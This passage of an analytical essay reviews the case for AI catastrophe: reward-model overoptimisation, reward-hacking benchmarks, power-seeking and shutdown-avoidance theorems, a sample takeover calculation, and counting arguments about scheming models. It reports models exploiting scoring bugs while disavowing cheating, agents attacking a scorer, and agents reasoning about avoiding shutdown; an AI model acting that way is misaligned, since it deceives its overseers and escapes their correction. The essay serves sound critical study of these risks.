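| KL divergence from the baseline | 2.6 bits |
| log₂ n | 4 bits |
| Average score on Yudkowsky's measure | 4.9 bits |

Picking at random from the top sixteenth of ordinary answers would give a KL divergence of exactly 4 bits. Best-of-16 picks an answer from the top sixteenth only 64 per cent of the time. It can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as before, so no answer contributes more than 4 bits to the average, and most contribute less.

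Yudkowsky's measure has no such ceiling. An answer in the top thousandth scores about 10 bits regardless of how the system found it, and best-of-16 sometimes finds one by luck. The average score for best-of-16 is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/16)/ln 2, or 4.9 bits. A single answer with no selection averages 1.44 bits, while the other two measures give it zero.

The gaps between the three figures hardly grow with n. For n = 60,000, the figures are about 14.4, 15.9 and 16.7 bits. But at low levels of optimisation, a claim about "4 bits" means little unless the measure is specified.

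*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also proves that the standard formula gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Suppose a model answers yes or no with equal probability and the reward model scores yes higher. Selection can at most make yes certain, so the true KL divergence never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each possible answer is so improbable that n samples are unlikely to include duplicates.

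### A large model in place of human judgement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this kind of optimisation affects the quality of answers. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher gold score counted as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and checked the results against the gold score.

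The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence in nats, and let R be the gold score, set to zero for the original model and measured in standard deviations. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted well:

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d)

The numbers α and β differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 4 nats, which takes n ≈ 150. It returns to zero at 16 nats, which would take n ≈ 24 million, and is negative beyond that. Halving β would double the peak score and move the peak to 16 nats.

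Larger proxies had lower values of β under both methods, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak for a given size. For reinforcement learning, α barely depended on proxy size. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Some changes to a model add to the divergence without affecting quality. For example, if a model ends half its answers with "Good luck" and half with "Hope this helps", training it to always use "Good luck" adds 1 bit.

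Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found little sign that the larger one exploited a proxy's flaws more. It started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, the gold score would rise on average by half as much as the proxy's and never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, if longer answers were better in the training data, a proxy might keep rewarding length well past the point where it helped.

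Fresh comparisons can correct such mistakes. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers divided the optimisation into m equal rounds and trained a new reward model for each. If α and β stayed the same and the distances d simply added up, the gold score under reinforcement learning would be

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln m).

With m rounds of training, each using a new reward model, the peak would be m times as high and m times as far away. This is expected to hold only up to some number of rounds. It also depends on people still being able to judge the answers and replace the reward model. According to the doom argument, they could not do this with a superintelligence.

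### When a small change hides a large error

Developers who use reinforcement learning often try to keep the model close to its original behaviour by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this penalty may not help. As in Maier and colleagues' proposal, the proxy reward U is the true value V plus an error X. Whether the penalty helps depends on the tail of the error's distribution. Kwa and colleagues call X heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

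Suppose the probability that the reward's error exceeds x is 1/x³. An error above a million then occurs once in 10¹⁸ of the original model's answers. If training makes the model produce such an answer once in 100,000 times, the average reward rises by more than 10, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.024. With heavy-tailed errors, training can therefore raise the average reward a lot while almost all the answers stay the same, so their true value hardly changes.

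Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but they use "catastrophic" in a milder sense than Cross and colleagues do. In Kwa and colleagues' result, people end up no better off than with the original model, rather than in the worst possible state.

If X and V are both light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the result reverses, and weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. Independence matters here. Suppose V is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy makes errors only on answers with V between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 2. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers that the proxy has overrated. As selection gets stricter, V settles at about 1 instead of rising for ever. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the overrated answers, the better ones need a smaller error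 to reach a high score.)

They then examined two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of tens of thousands of texts looked roughly normally distributed in most tests, which suggests light-tailed errors, although one test of the larger model was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model would score unusually highly. If a language model produced the best string found 1 per cent of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, and its KL divergence from the original model would be about 13 nats. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it might have missed a worse flaw.

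However, light-tailed, independent errors should not produce the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments depended on the true value, so that the features a proxy overrated also made answers worse. They concede that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavy tails. The tail theorems therefore describe one way optimisation can fail, but probably not the way it failed in the best-known measurements.

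### Newer measurements

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased n up to 8,192, which corresponds to about 8 nats, and measured how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The peak rose roughly in line with √(ln M), which grows by only 40 per cent when M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on ln M fitted almost as well.

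Their theory explains why more optimisation eventually stops helping. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a KL divergence of K nats can raise their average by at most σ√(2K). The comparisons set another limit, σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where p is the fraction of possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), the comparisons can't support further gains.

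The proxy in this theory scores each response at its expected true reward, given the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy harder can't lower the expected true reward, so the gains level off but don't turn into losses. A fall like the one in 2022 therefore requires a proxy that scores some of the selected responses too highly.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested a possible remedy for over-optimisation, using best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without the remedy, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew. Because the problems have known answers, measuring this decline didn't require a gold model. When the experimenters penalised responses that were unfamiliar to the reward model, accuracy kept improving as n increased.

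*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a related problem in models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. As the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favoured those with over-optimistic scores. Choosing candidates at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores, helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding constraint violations.

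### Reward hacking in current models

*Reward hacking* is when a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes some of it to "optimization amplification", in which strong optimisation leads a system to systematically exploit small flaws in a proxy. The idea is close to MIRI's older slogan, but the survey applies it to the training and use of existing models.

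Recent models can over-optimise deliberately. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes AI systems that exploited bugs in scoring code instead of solving the problems they had been given. METR found that the models knew users didn't want this and disavowed cheating when asked, so the failure did not come from misunderstanding what people wanted.

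How often models reward hack depends heavily on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with opportunities to take shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Exploit rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in synthetic machine-learning tasks, judges classed 57.1 per cent of runs by seven frontier agents as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid.

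*BAITBENCH* presents its figure as a lower bound on how often agents will inflate their scores when they can. The much lower rates in the other benchmark are evidence against such a general claim. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, advises against pooling such rates because they depend on the task and on the software around the model. It also avoids concluding that larger models hack more.

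The clearest evidence that optimisation increases reward hacking comes from two related DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3 exploited shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of cases, compared with 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, which had undergone further reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* treats the comparison as suggestive because it covers one model family. The two rates also come without a KL divergence, so they can't be placed on a curve like Gao and colleagues'.

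In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that made the test environment harder to exploit cut the rate of reward hacking by 88 per cent without reducing success at the tasks. But models that almost never exploited the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, where legitimate solutions were more difficult to find.

Pursuing a score can also cause harm outside the test. METR (2026) found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to do so mainly to understand how an automatic scorer worked.

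### From test scores to the world

Developers can set a counterpart of Cross and colleagues' optimising power k when they train a language model. If they reward the model for its score minus w times its KL divergence from the original model, the ideal result is the Boltzmann optimiser with k = 1/w and the original model's answers as the baseline. But this optimiser's state space consists of texts, and doubling every score has the same effect as doubling k, so a value of k from training can't be carried over to a theorem about states of the world.

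The curves also cover a limited range. Gao and colleagues' longest best-of-n experiment reached about 10 nats, and their formula predicts unlimited losses if extended far enough. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it gives a gold score of −15 standard deviations at 100 nats, which may be lower than any text can score. The formula could also underestimate losses. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might break down once models were capable enough to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and the agents in the later benchmarks already look for flaws in how people score them.

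It is also unclear how to count nats for a system that acts for a long time, because the published curves measure divergence per answer. An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each shifted by an average of 0.01 nats, accumulates 10 nats in total, but this might not have the same effect as 10 nats of selection on a single answer.

A falling gold score is also a much smaller loss than the doom argument requires. A score of zero means the answers are no better than before optimisation, and a negative score means they are worse. Developers who notice the decline can return to an earlier version of the model. The experiments support the claim that optimising a learned proxy can eventually reduce what it was meant to increase, but the worst outcome in these tests is a bad answer. How much people could lose in the world depends on how bad the available outcomes are, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's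 theorem.

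## Whether most objectives make power useful

An AI could push the world into a terrible state only if it controlled enough of the world to get there. The doom argument relies on instrumental convergence to explain why nearly any objective would lead a capable AI to seek that control. Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's idea that very different final goals favour the same intermediate ones. Bostrom inferred in 2012 that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these intermediate goals because they are useful. Carlsmith applies the idea to power in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), arguing that AI systems with problematic objectives will by default have incentives to seek power because it helps with pursuing objectives.

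In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) separates three easily confused claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The doom argument depends on the third claim, which is much stronger than the first.

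### Power as average achievable value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) developed a mathematical version of the thesis, partly to answer critics who thought it merely projected human instincts onto machines. In the model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function R gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning that it always acts to maximise its expected reward.

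The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V* is the most reward that the agent can expect to collect from s onwards, and E is an average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s already, which the agent can't change. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state for ever has a power of 1/2, the average reward. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, and with three states it is 3/4.

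These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If they all rewarded only being switched off, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore make a claim about "most" reward functions. They take any reward function and consider every way of permuting its rewards among the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if at least as many permutations favour the first action as favour the second, for every starting function.

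The choice that gives an agent more power isn't always optimal for most reward functions. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can go to a junction that leads to three end states or to another that leads to only two of them. The first junction has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3. Yet going to the second is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because the first is a longer route to the two end states they share.

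### Counting the ways to be switched off

Suppose an AI can either let people switch it off, which leads to one end state, or stay on and complete one of three projects, each of which leads to a different end state. Its reward depends only on the end state. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four end states, and each state gets the highest reward in six of them. Shutdown is therefore best in six cases, and staying on is best in the other 18, or three quarters.

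Turner and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run tends not to end up in any one particular state if it could stay in others instead. Models of AI systems often represent shutdown as one state that the agent can never leave, so the agent tends to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, running into the nearest ghost leads to one final state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. But the same result implies that a robot tends not to stay for ever on one particular spot in the middle of a room, so it isn't specific to shutdown.

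The tendency is weaker in an impatient agent. Suppose an AI that stays on must first pass through a waiting state with its own reward, and all rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The share of reward functions that favour staying on is then 0.5 + 0.25γ, where γ is the discount factor. This share is 50 per cent when γ is 0 and 62.5 per cent when γ is 0.5, and it approaches 75 per cent as γ approaches 1.

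The count also depends on how the states are described. Suppose the AI can choose which of four numbers its screen shows after it shuts down, and each number counts as a separate end state. There are now seven end states, each equally likely to be best, and the AI stays on in only three. The share of reward functions that favour staying on falls to three sevenths, or about 43 per cent. Shutdown now has a power of 4/5, compared with 3/4 for staying on, although the AI has gained only a choice of number.

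The theorem requires a symmetry in which relabelling the states turns the options after one action into a copy of some or all of the options after the other. A single off state can swap places with any of the three projects, so the theorem implies that most objectives favour staying on. With four off states, each project can swap places with a different off state, leaving one over, so most objectives now favour shutdown.

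The theorem also counts every permutation equally, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice. Most objectives that developers might train would presumably not depend on the number on a blank machine's screen, and for those objectives the four off states are effectively one. If nine objectives in ten didn't depend on the number and the rest were random, about 72 per cent would favour staying on. But that figure relies on a judgement about which differences matter to objectives, and the theorem doesn't provide that judgement.

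Thorstad turns this into a dilemma for defenders of the theorem. He replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders can accept this, but then developers have an easy way to make AI safe. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same, but then they can't count states to show that the agent would avoid shutdown either.

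The second reply seems more plausible. All the dreams would score the same on an objective about the outside world, but the things an AI could do while awake would score differently. This gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown only if it has an objective of that kind, so defenders also need evidence that training produces such objectives.

### Taking resources from one region for another

An earlier model, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015, deals directly with resources. It divides the universe into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions over time. The agent can invest resources in any region. A *cheap lunch* is a strategy for a region that always returns at least what the agent invested and sometimes returns more. Thorstad sets out their three theorems, which are roughly these:

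- If the agent is indifferent to a region, adding a cheap lunch there to an optimal strategy leaves the strategy optimal.
- If the extra resources would increase its utility elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
- If the agent does care about the region, every optimal strategy still does so when the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's condition can matter to the agent.

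Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. Turning a 1 into a useless X releases one unit of energy, and turning a 0 into a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible but gives the regions different weights. Suppose the region where people live contains a hundred 1s and another region contains a hundred 0s. If the agent values each 1 at 0.2 points in the human region and 1 point elsewhere, it will turn all the human region's 1s into Xs and use the energy to fill the other region with 1s, losing 20 points and gaining 100. If it values each 1 in the human region at 2 points, it will leave them alone, because it would lose 200 points to gain 100.

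Thorstad objects that designers choose these weights and could simply make the human region's weight large. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had partly anticipated this, noting that an agent with a large weight still interferes with the human region in order to fill it with 1s, and that what people want is more complicated than a count of 1s. Thorstad answers that their theorems don't show that human preferences are too complicated for a machine to model. They therefore disagree about how closely an AI's objective matches human values, and the theorems take that objective as given.

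He also points out that trade-offs between regions are often right, and that governments make them all the time by moving resources from one place to another. Philosophers have proposed many ways to rule out the worst trade-offs, such as limits on utility, aversion to risk and absolute prohibitions. Thorstad suggests multiplying an action's utility by the probability that people would judge it morally non-catastrophic. An action worth 100 with a 10 per cent probability would then score 10, below the 45 scored by an action worth 50 with a 90 per cent probability. But an action worth 1,000 with the same 10 per cent probability would score 100, above both. Thorstad's alternative, ignoring any action whose probability is below a threshold, avoids this problem but still requires the AI to estimate the probability well for actions unlike any that people have judged.

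### Power to achieve goals and power over people

In Turner and colleagues' theorems, power means the ability to achieve a range of objectives, not power over humanity. Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that an agent could seek this kind of power to save whales or benefit humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents who care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense disempowers others.

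Thorstad calls this gap *premise shifting*. An AI might avoid shutdown by hiding, bargaining or making itself useful, none of which requires disempowering humanity. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that agents with unknown goals may tend to keep their options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

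Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, even if most permutations of those values would favour a different choice. Thorstad imagines someone who could help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. A decent person ranks helping first. If the four options have different values, 18 of the 24 permutations of those values (three quarters, as in the shutdown case) rank a crime first. Nobody would conclude that a decent person has a 75 per cent chance of committing a crime, or that adding more possible crimes makes one more likely.

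The count would be informative if an AI's values could easily have been any of the permutations. Thorstad thinks this unlikely for an agent that can learn values, even imperfectly, from reasonably well-chosen training. Turner and colleagues similarly concede that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power only "in the absence of prior information". Designers usually try to specify good rewards, although Turner and colleagues add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

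Thorstad's 2024 paper also discusses Müller and Cannon's complaint that an agent clever enough to defeat humanity should be able to consider reasons not to, which he calls the "wise fool" problem. This is a fair criticism of the models, since a reward function attached to a list of states is a crude picture of a mind. But METR's reward-hacking models showed that understanding what people want doesn't guarantee doing it. Thorstad recognises that motivation is a separate question, and argues that defenders have to show, rather than assume, that a superintelligent AI would lack the motivation to act on those reasons.

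### Ranking options without knowing the goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to find what is right in the thesis while making fewer assumptions. His agent maximises expected utility and faces a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. He assumes only that swapping the outcomes' utilities in the agent's unknown utility function leaves the probabilities unchanged, that no range of utility functions is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He calls such an agent a *random agent*.

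At each point, the agent has a set of *lotteries* available, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about. It has more power if this set is larger. Tarsney compares four meanings of "larger" for an agent choosing between two options:

| What the more powerful option offers | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that the other offers, and more | More likely than not |
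| Every lottery that the other offers, with room to change each one slightly in any direction | Certain |
| As in the first row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely as not |
| As in the second row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | More likely than not |

The results in the first two rows don't rely on counting states, so they provide a better argument for survival than the shutdown count does. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left. Tarsney suggests that, with some idealisation, a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as many lotteries as destruction does.

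The same reasoning applies to the AI with four numbers on its screen. If it can stay on and still switch itself off later, it can reach all seven end states by staying on. If the delay doesn't matter, no objective favours immediate shutdown. Three sevenths of objectives favour staying on, and the other four sevenths are indifferent. Splitting the off state changes how many objectives give the AI a reason to avoid shutdown, but it can't create a reason to prefer shutdown. However, if the AI's objective includes obeying people, switching itself off later doesn't make up for having refused.

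Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and power then often fails to rank them. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power, or by anything else, can predict the choices of a random agent in the way the thesis requires. His proof uses two options that appeal to different kinds of agent. With four possible outcomes, they work like this:

- The agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each.
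- The agent can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

An easy-to-please agent values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Its expected utility is 1 if it rules out the bad outcome and 5/6 if it favours a good one. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Its expected utility is only 1/3 if it rules out a bad outcome and 1/2 if it favours the good one. The agents choose differently, so no ranking of the two options by power would predict both choices, and an observer has to know something about an agent's goal to predict what it will choose.

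Tarsney makes an exception for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would give any agent that maximises expected utility nearly the most utility it could get. The agent will pursue it unless its prospects are already very good or doing so has serious drawbacks. Suppose an AI expects a utility of 0.6 if it cooperates with people, about 1 if it takes over and 0 if it tries and fails. Trying has the higher expected utility if the chance of success is above 60 per cent. If cooperation is worth 0.95, the chance must be above 95 per cent.

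This exception matters more to the doom argument than the rule does, because a superintelligence is assumed to be capable of taking over. But the fact that power is useful doesn't show that takeover is possible. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be little help in predicting what AI agents will do in a world with many strong competitors, where nobody can hope for absolute power.

One agent's power also doesn't have to come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, each so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. Each of them then has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and refuse to give way, they compete for power, at least in part. An AI with goals that people oppose would be in this position, but Tarsney leaves open when such an agent would need to disempower its rivals. He also doesn't claim that the goals of actual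 AI systems will be anything like random.

### Agents that are not optimal

Real AI systems rarely follow optimal policies, as Turner and colleagues recognise. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore replaces optimality with a weaker condition. A decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a reward function, is *retargetable* from outcomes A to outcomes B if some fixed rearrangement of the settings always turns a preference for A into a preference for B. (Flint's retargetability instead concerns physical changes to a system.) If n different rearrangements do this without producing duplicates, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

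In their example, Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and a procedure that maximises reward would choose a fruit in four of them. But a procedure can meet the condition without maximising anything. It could read a number from 1 to 6 and choose death only if the number is 1. The condition even covers a procedure that ignores its settings and picks one of the three outcomes at random, though not one that always chooses death.

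This answers the objection that the original theorem applies only to perfect agents, but it uses "seeking power" in a much weaker sense. A program that picks at random survives two thirds of the time without planning, gathering resources or resisting anyone who gets in its way. The result still depends on how many outcomes the modeller puts in each set.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the condition to training, which takes a reward function and produces an AI system. They speculate that more useful training methods will be more retargetable, because developers want to direct AI to many tasks. They also speculate that advanced reinforcement learning will therefore produce power-seeking systems under most reward functions. Thorstad replies that these claims go well beyond what Turner and Tadepalli prove. Turner and Tadepalli themselves caution that a trained system's goal may differ from the reward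 function used to train it.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) deals with training more directly. Krakovna and Kramar define the *training-compatible goal set* as the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume the agent learns one of them. They then consider a new situation where the agent can shut down or avoid shutdown. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that it will probably avoid shutdown.

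This is a better answer to Thorstad's objection about permutations, because it considers only goals that fit the training. If nothing in training resembled the new situation, goals that rank shutdown first and goals that rank it last could fit the rewards equally well. But the probability of avoiding shutdown still depends on how likely the agent is to learn each goal in the set. Training that rewarded accepting shutdown in many different situations would remove some of the goals that favour avoiding it. Carlsmith expects AI systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives to seek power by default, but he allows that it might not be very hard to train them out of it if developers actively try.

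## Whether training produces catastrophic objectives

The power-seeking theorems take as given which objectives training is likely to leave in a model. One answer to Chalmers's request for explicit premises, a 2023 version of the doom argument for analytic philosophers, tries to fill this gap. Without its intermediate steps, it runs like this:

1. Most possible utility functions are hostile to human values.
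2. An unreliable process for choosing an AI's utility function will therefore most likely choose a hostile one.
3. Natural selection was unreliable in this way. Its goal was the spread of genes, but it gave people various proxies for that goal.
4. Gradient descent is similar to natural selection.
5. Gradient descent is therefore unreliable too, and will most likely give an AI a hostile utility function.

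Not every step of the argument is deductively valid, as its author admits. The first premise rests on the claim that resources are limited, so maximising one utility function leaves less for the others. But in the island example, competition for land left people with no farmland only if the machine's objective kept rising until the land ran out.

The second step has a bigger gap, because it assumes that an unreliable process is random. A postman who misdelivers one letter in ten usually leaves it next door, even though nearly all the houses in the country are miles away. If training always missed the trainer's objective but stayed within a small ε of it everywhere, the AI would do little harm. The argument therefore has to show where the errors fall as well as how often they occur.

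### Natural selection and gradient descent

In one sense the two processes are certainly similar. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes both in the form

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ,

where Δθ is the change in an organism's traits or a network's weights. The force f is usually the slope of performance, M rescales it, b covers effects such as momentum, and ξ is random noise. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out that Lande's equation, a standard result in evolutionary biology, is "literally gradient ascent".

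However, Frank describes his formula as a mathematical structure and not an empirical hypothesis. It also covers Bayesian updating, so if fitting the formula made a process unreliable, Bayesian updating would be an unreliable way to learn from evidence. The analogy needs a more specific likeness, and in detail the two processes differ a good deal:

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
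| What varies | Genes, across a population | The weights of one network |
| What earns a good score | Surviving and reproducing | Low error or high reward on tasks the trainer chose |
| How often changes happen | Once a generation | After each batch of examples |
| What the feedback contains | How many offspring each variant leaves | How the score would change with each weight |

Lande's equation predicts how much a trait's average will change in a generation by multiplying the slope of fitness by the trait's genetic variance in the population. If the slope is 0.5 and the variance is 0.04, the average rises by 0.02. If there is no genetic variance, the average doesn't change, however useful a change would be. Gradient descent needs no such variance, since it calculates a slope for every weight and can adjust them all at once. Genes also only build a brain, which then learns on its own, whereas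 gradient descent adjusts the weights that produce a model's answers.

These differences should make gradient descent much better at producing behaviour that scores well, but they don't help it select between objectives that produce the same behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog aims at flies or at little black dots. As long as the dots are nearly always flies, either aim gets the frog the same meals, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. Gradient descent would have the same problem, because a difference that never affects the score doesn't affect the gradient.

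A breeder could separate the two aims by releasing black pellets among the flies. Developers can run similar tests, since they choose the training tasks and can inspect the result and start again. This seems to be the difference between training and evolution that matters most for the inference, but it helps only with situations that developers think of and can create. Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares support their thesis with the evolutionary analogy instead of evidence. The analogy does show that a selection process can produce minds that pursue something other than what it selected for, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

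### Counting the objectives that fit

The *counting argument* is another argument for the same conclusion. According to it, training will probably miss the intended objective because so many others would do equally well in training. Carlsmith applied a version of it to *schemers*, models that behave well in training in order to pursue other aims later. A schemer could earn high reward with almost any objective, while a model that isn't scheming would need a fairly specific one.

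*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises the underlying problem. It separates a training environment into a description of the world and a training objective, and defines when the environment is ambiguous between two goals. It proves that training in an ambiguous environment can produce *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a different goal. The proof establishes only that this is possible, and the counting argument is an attempt to show how likely it is.

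*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Its example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answers to all 992. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of those functions also gets at least half of the other problems right. If training were equally likely to pick any function that fits the 992 problems, no network would ever learn to add, but networks do learn to add.

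Belrose and Pope describe experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on images outside the training set. These networks classified the training images almost perfectly but got fewer than 53 per cent of new ones right, where guessing would get 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent on new images, even though bad networks lay close to its path. Like the theorems about catastrophic proxies, the experiments show that bad solutions exist, but not that they are likely.

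In the discussion that followed, Hubinger replied that we should count ways of implementing a function, not functions. Suppose a program of n bits has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that shorter programs count for more. A program that memorises the 992 answers needs about 14,200 bits to list them, and its other answers can be anything. Specifying those other answers takes a further m bits, which divides the program's weight by 2ᵐ, but there are 2ᵐ possible sets of them, so the two factors cancel. Together, the memorising programs weigh about 2^−14,200. If a program that adds takes 1,000 bits, it outweighs all of them combined by a factor of about 2^13,200. The weighted count therefore predicts that the network learns to add.

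Steven Byrnes, another participant, applied similar reasoning to objectives. Writing "helpfulness" into a program takes h bits. A schemer can pursue whatever happens to be in its goal slot, so specifying its goal takes no bits overall. If the machinery for deception takes d extra bits, schemers outweigh helpful models by a factor of 2^(h − d). This factor is about a million if h = 100 and d = 80, and about a millionth if the two numbers are swapped.

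Nobody has measured h or d for a neural network. Byrnes argues that d adds little in a powerful AI, because such a system would need to be able to plan and deceive anyway. He accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, which counts against schemers if training favours fast programs. He also thinks the count is negligible evidence of doom if models can't yet, for other reasons, recognise training and play along with it.

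Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises by itself at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting the counting argument isn't enough to justify so low a figure, which depends on their claims about what training favours. For instance, they say that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape.

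Both sides therefore need a probability measure μ over trained models. If S is the set of models that score well in training and C is the subset with catastrophic objectives, the probability of a catastrophic objective, given good training scores, is

μ(C) / μ(S).

The number of objectives in C doesn't determine this ratio. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a 2026 post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a straight line across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if the line joins two random points on the edge, 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point in the circle, and 1/2 if it is drawn at a right angle to a radius through a random point on that radius.

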